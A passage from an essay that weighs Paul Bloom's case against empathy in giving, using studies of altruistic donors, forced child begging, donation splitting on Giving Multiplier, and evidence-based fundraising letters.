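The scans don't show that this is why they donated. The researchers tested donors after the operation, which may itself change how someone responds to pain. The donors needed much more pressure on the thumb to report the same amount of pain (40 pounds per square inch, compared with 26). The anterior insula responds to many things besides pain, so the similar patterns might mean that donors treat a stranger's distress as important without feeling it themselves. Donors also give various reasons for donating.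 *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on children who choose to become vegetarian, notes that the motives people give for extreme altruism range from religious faith to explicit utilitarian reasoning.

People who give a kidney to a stranger also don't usually choose the recipient, which is the kind of choice in which Bloom thinks empathy misleads us. A hospital or transplant organisation chooses, using medical compatibility and priority rules, so the donor's feelings for a particular patient can't move that patient up the list. Empathy could therefore be an excellent reason to offer a kidney even if it is a poor way to decide who gets it. *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*, which studied the same two groups of altruists, calls organ donation an act of "radical impartiality" but not one that explicitly aims to do the most good.

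### A test that would separate them

Some people say they feel a physical sensation in their own body when they see someone else in pain, which makes it possible to study shared feeling more directly. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) let these people, and others without such sensations, give up money to reduce the pain of someone they were watching. Those who felt the sensations increased their donations more steeply than the others as the other person's pain got worse. By the principle behind Bloom's argument, this counts in favour of their feelings, because they varied with how much help the person needed. But there was only one person to help, so the experiment couldn't show whether shared pain draws money away from a larger number of people elsewhere.

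To find that out, researchers would have to measure shared feeling separately from concern and let people decide how to spend their own money. Participants could earn $50, watch someone from their own town in pain, and then choose between paying to treat that person and paying to treat ten people abroad whom they haven't seen. Other participants would choose between ten people in their town and one abroad, so that researchers could tell whether people were responding to distance or to numbers.

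O'Connell and her colleagues mention research in which dulling people's own pain also dulled their brain's response to other people's pain. Researchers could give half the participants a painkiller and the rest a dummy pill, then ask everyone how much of the person's pain they had felt and, separately, how much they wanted the person to get better. If the painkiller reduced the shared pain but not the concern, and more of the money then went to the ten people abroad, Bloom would have strong evidence that empathy had been misdirecting the money. If people kept more of the $50 instead, his critics would be right that shared pain had motivated people to give. If people felt less of the pain but still favoured the person from their own town just as much, the favouritism would have to come from something else, possibly compassion.

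## Dividing a gift between a favourite charity and an effective one

In his Carnegie talk, Bloom described a kind of giving that he thinks feels good and does harm. Affluent visitors to India and Africa find it almost impossible to refuse a child who begs, he said, but their money supports criminal organisations that enslave children and often maim them. When he once used this example on a radio programme, a pastor on the show was shocked. She loved giving to beggars because it created a personal connection that she couldn't get from Oxfam's website. Bloom had no good reply, but years later he decided that giving to child beggars suits someone who wants a warm glow, while someone who wants to make the world better should do something else.

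The pastor could object that Bloom considers only what the giver gets out of the meeting. A child most people walk past may also be glad that someone stopped. But the pastor could stop and talk without giving money, so it still matters where the money goes.

### Who gets the money

*Begging for Change* (Delap 2009), a report for the charity Anti-Slavery International, describes research with children who beg in Albania, Greece, India and Senegal. Of 12 children interviewed at length in Delhi, six said their parents forced them to beg, and three begged in connection with drug addiction. Of 53 Albanian children, about a third said someone forced them to beg, nearly always a parent. Researchers found only a few cases involving criminal gangs. Delap thinks such cases are probably rare, though the data were too thin for firm conclusions.

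Senegal comes closest to Bloom's description. All 107 students from Koranic boarding schools who took part had to beg, and teachers often used violence to make them. Tremeau (2018), in *Ending forced child begging*, reports that the practice is also common in neighbouring countries. Delap classes forced begging for the benefit of anyone outside the family as slavery or something close to it, so Bloom's word "enslaves" is fair here, even though a religious teacher profits rather than a gangster.

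The claim about maiming has much less support. In *Begging Cases* (2015), an answer to a parliamentary question, India's Ministry of Home Affairs said that Delhi Police had received no reports since 2011 of gangs abducting and mutilating children to make them beg. An article in Business Standard calls India's "begging mafia" a damaging myth. The police record is weak evidence, though, because officers hardly ever spoke to child beggars and so wouldn't have heard much about gangs. They picked up only 31 in more than three years, according to the same answer, while a survey by the Institute for Human Development counted 4,871 children and adolescents begging in the city.

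Bloom's advice is better supported than his facts. Delap also wants the public to know that the money may end up with people who exploit the child, and to have other ways to help. But she says someone must first protect children and their families from losing the income, a condition Bloom leaves out. If a mother sends her son to beg at the traffic lights because the family has no other money, and drivers stop giving, the family may eat less.

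### Letting donors do both

Bloom's answer makes the pastor choose between the feeling and the result. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, tested what donors do when they don't have to choose. (Greene is the psychologist who scanned people's brains while they considered the trolley cases.)

In the main experiment, 895 Americans named the charity they cared about most. Most of them then read about Deworm the World, which the researchers said experts considered about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. Participants decided how much of $100 to donate and how much to keep, and the researchers carried out the decision of one person chosen at random. Some could give only to one charity or the other, while others could also split the gift equally:

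| | Had to choose one | Could also split |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only to their favourite | 82.3% | 45.6% |
| Gave half to each | – | 51.6% |
| Gave only to Deworm the World | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| Average gift to Deworm the World | $8.23 | $14.51 |

The option to split raised the average gift to Deworm the World by 76 per cent. The share of people who gave it everything fell from about 18 per cent to 3, but many more people went from giving it nothing to giving it half. Total donations didn't differ reliably, so the extra money seems to have come mostly from what the favourite charities would otherwise have received.

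The result was similar when the effective charity worked on animal welfare or on preventing global catastrophes. In an exploratory comparison, though, 42 per cent of Indian participants chose the effective charity even when they couldn't split their gift, and the option to split didn't raise the amount they gave to it. The strong attachment to a favourite charity may therefore be partly specific to Americans.

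### Why half feels like enough

Caviola and Greene think most donors mainly want to support a cause that means something to them, but also have a weaker wish to do a lot of good. Once they have given a fair amount to their favourite charity, giving it more adds little satisfaction, and they can satisfy the weaker wish by giving the rest to an effective one.

In one experiment, 242 people made a series of choices between giving everything to their favourite charity and splitting the gift, in various proportions, between it and an effective one. The proportion who accepted the split rose from 31 to 46 per cent when the favourite's share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, but only from 59 to 64 per cent when its share rose from 60 to 90 per cent. In another experiment, people who chose an equal split felt that it supported their personal cause almost as well as giving everything would, but rated its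 effectiveness exactly halfway between that of the two charities.

Some people also just like to divide things up. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a 2025 replication of earlier work on biases in giving, people divided money between two charities that helped the same groups with the same problems. One could save a life for $10,000 and the other for $12,500. People gave the less efficient charity about 19 per cent on average, though they had no personal tie to it. Caviola and Greene allowed for this habit by offering three different splits, each pairing the favourite with another charity. A majority, 56 per cent, chose the partner described as highly effective, while 21 per cent chose the one described as popular. Effectiveness does seem to attract donors, although they may have been picking whatever was easiest to justify to the researchers.

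If $50 to a hospice feels almost as good as $100, the donor's feeling is insensitive to scope, because $50 pays for only half as much nursing. Caviola and Greene use the same fault that Bloom complains about. They do it openly, since donors set the split themselves, but a donor who cares about the hospice's patients has a reason to mind that they get half as much.

### Who pays for the match

Few donors would think to split a gift unprompted, so Caviola and Greene added matching funds. In an experiment with 421 people, they topped up gifts by 5 per cent if donors gave everything to their favourite charity, 25 per cent if donors split the gift equally and 50 per cent if donors gave everything to the effective charity. The average gift to the effective charity rose from $17.77 to $27.47, or 55 per cent. The match cost an average of $3.73 per person, so each matching dollar brought in about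 $2.60 for the effective charity.

In November 2020 they opened a website, Giving Multiplier, that works as follows:

1. The donor names any registered American charity and picks another from a list that experts recommend.
2. She enters a total and moves a slider to divide it. The site adds between 9 and 90 per cent to both gifts, with a higher rate the more she gives to the recommended charity.
3. Before paying, she can redirect the recommended charity's part into the fund that matches later donors' gifts.

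The third step, giving to the matching fund, keeps the scheme going. In the first 14 months, the average donation added $185 to the fund and drew $49 from it. But only 38 per cent of donations added anything, so the scheme relies on a generous minority.

The matching money comes from earlier donors who have already given it away, so it isn't new money. In a post for effective altruists, Caviola and Greene explain that someone who accepts a match influences which charities receive the money and, by drawing on the fund, encourages others to refill it. Donors have to confirm that they understand this. Caviola and Greene estimated that each matching dollar on the site led to about $1.50 in extra gifts to effective charities, which is less than in the experiment. The estimate depends on what donors said they would have done otherwise.

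Since its launch, Giving Multiplier has handled 18,560 donations worth $6.7 million, of which $4.4 million went to the recommended charities. Growth has been uneven, with monthly figures adding up to about $1.2 million for 2021, $0.6 million for 2023 and $1.8 million for 2025. Caviola and Greene had suggested that the approach could grow by several orders of magnitude, because about half the people in their experiments were willing to split their gifts. But those people were offered the choice, while donors have to find the website. Podcasts on science and happiness brought in many of the early donors, while thousands of likes on Reddit and Twitter led to very few gifts.

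### How much should the favourite get?

In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Yudkowsky advises donors to buy warm feelings ("fuzzies") separately from units of good done ("utilons"). He tells an imaginary new billionaire to buy the feelings by anonymously giving $10,000 to a poor woman who is about to drop out of college. The billionaire should then coldly calculate where money does the most good, and spend at least 20 times as much there. Yudkowsky thinks a $10 million cheque to a breast cancer charity is a poor way to buy either, because it brings the donor less joy than turning one person's life around and does far less good than the best charities could.

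Bloom objects to using one gift both to warm the donor's heart and to help effectively. A donor who splits her money between a guide dog charity and mosquito nets is making two gifts, each for its own purpose, so he disagrees with Caviola and Greene mainly about how much should go to each. He also requires that the heart-warming gift actually help, which would rule out giving to a child who has to hand the money to an abusive teacher.

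Peter Singer reached a similar view in responding to the writer Larissa MacFarquhar, who feared that people would "crush their moral roots" if they stopped supporting research into a disease that had affected someone close to them. Singer replied that effective altruists care about consequences, so they would have to change tactics if this happened. He suggested that someone whose child had died of leukaemia might give modestly to leukaemia research and more to a charity that helps children in developing countries.

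These proposals differ a great deal in what they achieve. The table shows a gift of $1,000, with the good it does measured in units of what $1 achieves at the favourite charity:

| How the donor divides $1,000 | To the effective charity | Good done if that charity is 100 times as effective | Good done if it is twice as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the favourite | $0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
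| Median in the experiment when people set their own split | $250 | 25,750 | 1,250 |
| Median on Giving Multiplier in its first 14 months | $600 | 60,400 | 1,600 |
| Yudkowsky's 20 to 1 | $952 | about 95,300 | about 1,950 |
| Everything to the effective charity | $1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

A strict effective altruist will object to every row but the last. Someone who gives $13,750 and follows the site's median split sends $5,500 to her favourite charity, about what GiveWell has estimated it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. Caviola and Greene concede that a dollar given to an ineffective charity can't also go to an effective one.

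Splitting a gift does far more good if the donor would otherwise have given everything to her favourite charity, as most people in the experiment did, but it saves fewer lives if she would have given it all to mosquito nets. Caviola and Greene therefore offer splitting as a way to reach people new to effective giving, and they don't want it to replace the usual arguments for giving effectively.

Singer's endorsement on the Giving Multiplier site is not true for some donors. He says they can support a favourite charity and "still not give less" to the most effective one they can find. The match is never more than 90 per cent, so if a donor splits $100 equally, the effective charity gets at most $95, less than the full $100. If the donor gives it $80, a 25 per cent match is enough to bring the total to $100, but the matching money comes from earlier donors who had originally set it aside for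 effective charities.

Nobody in this discussion has good evidence that giving to a favourite charity helps a donor stay generous over the years. Yudkowsky suspects that his altruism would fade if he walked past people he could help, but says he has never pushed himself far enough to find out. Caviola and Greene measured only what people gave on the day of the study.

### Adding evidence to an emotional letter

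A charity can try to appeal to both emotion and concern for effectiveness in one letter, rather than have donors divide their gifts. Wood and Karlan (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tested this with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with training. Some past donors received an emotional story about one person the charity had helped. Others received the same story with a different last paragraph, which said rigorous scientific methods had shown that the programme worked.

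Overall, the scientific paragraph changed neither how many people gave nor how much, but it seemed to have opposite effects on larger and smaller past donors. According to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, people who had previously given $100 or more gave $12.98 more than the comparison average of $92.17. Among those who had given less than $100, the share who donated fell by 1.4 percentage points from 27.5 per cent.

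Wood and Karlan suggest that large donors care more about results, while small donors give for the warm glow, which analysis spoils. This resembles the weakly supported claim that arithmetic lowered gifts for Rokia. The scientific paragraph also replaced the end of the story, so a simpler possibility is that small donors missed the emotional ending more than they minded the science.

The finding about large donors fits Caviola and Greene's finding that people who gave more in total also gave a larger share to the effective charity. But the letter said that Freedom from Hunger's programme worked, without asking anyone to compare charities. The fact that a programme works is no reason to move money to it from a charity that works better.

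### Ties that people have thought about

Yudkowsky and Singer treat the gift to a favourite charity mainly as a way to keep the donor motivated. A review of Bloom's book in Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that resistance to effective altruism often comes from "deeply considered beliefs" that root people's identities and moral commitments in their local communities, rather than from too much empathy. Acemoglu similarly asks whether civic duty, including a willingness to help others directly, is part of a meaningful life.

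Suppose a woman gives every year to the hospice that nursed her father. She may not feel anyone's pain when she writes the cheque. She thinks she owes the hospice something, and would still think so after reading GiveWell's figures. People who notice that a photograph has swayed them often wish it hadn't, but she has no such regret. Bloom's evidence that empathy is biased doesn't show that she is making a mistake.

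The pastor's reason for giving to beggars is weaker, because she valued the contact itself and had no history with the children. She might find some of that contact elsewhere. According to the same review, GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, had introduced a kind of sponsorship that let donors connect with those they helped.

Bloom could reply that people can think hard about a belief and still be wrong, as many thoughtful defenders of racial loyalty have been. He could also say that gratitude is a reason to give the hospice something, but not to give it everything. A bereaved parent who gives to leukaemia research partly to honour a child can honour the child with a modest sum, as Singer proposed.

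A split is less satisfactory for someone who supports her town's only food bank because she wants her neighbours to eat. Half the money buys half the food, however good she feels about giving it. She can still defend giving the food bank everything, but she has to say how much more she owes a neighbour than a stranger. If a charity abroad does twice as much good with each dollar, she needs to count a neighbour's welfare at least twice as heavily as a stranger's, and many people would. If the charity does 100 times as much good, she needs to count a neighbour's welfare at least 100 times as heavily, which is much harder to defend.
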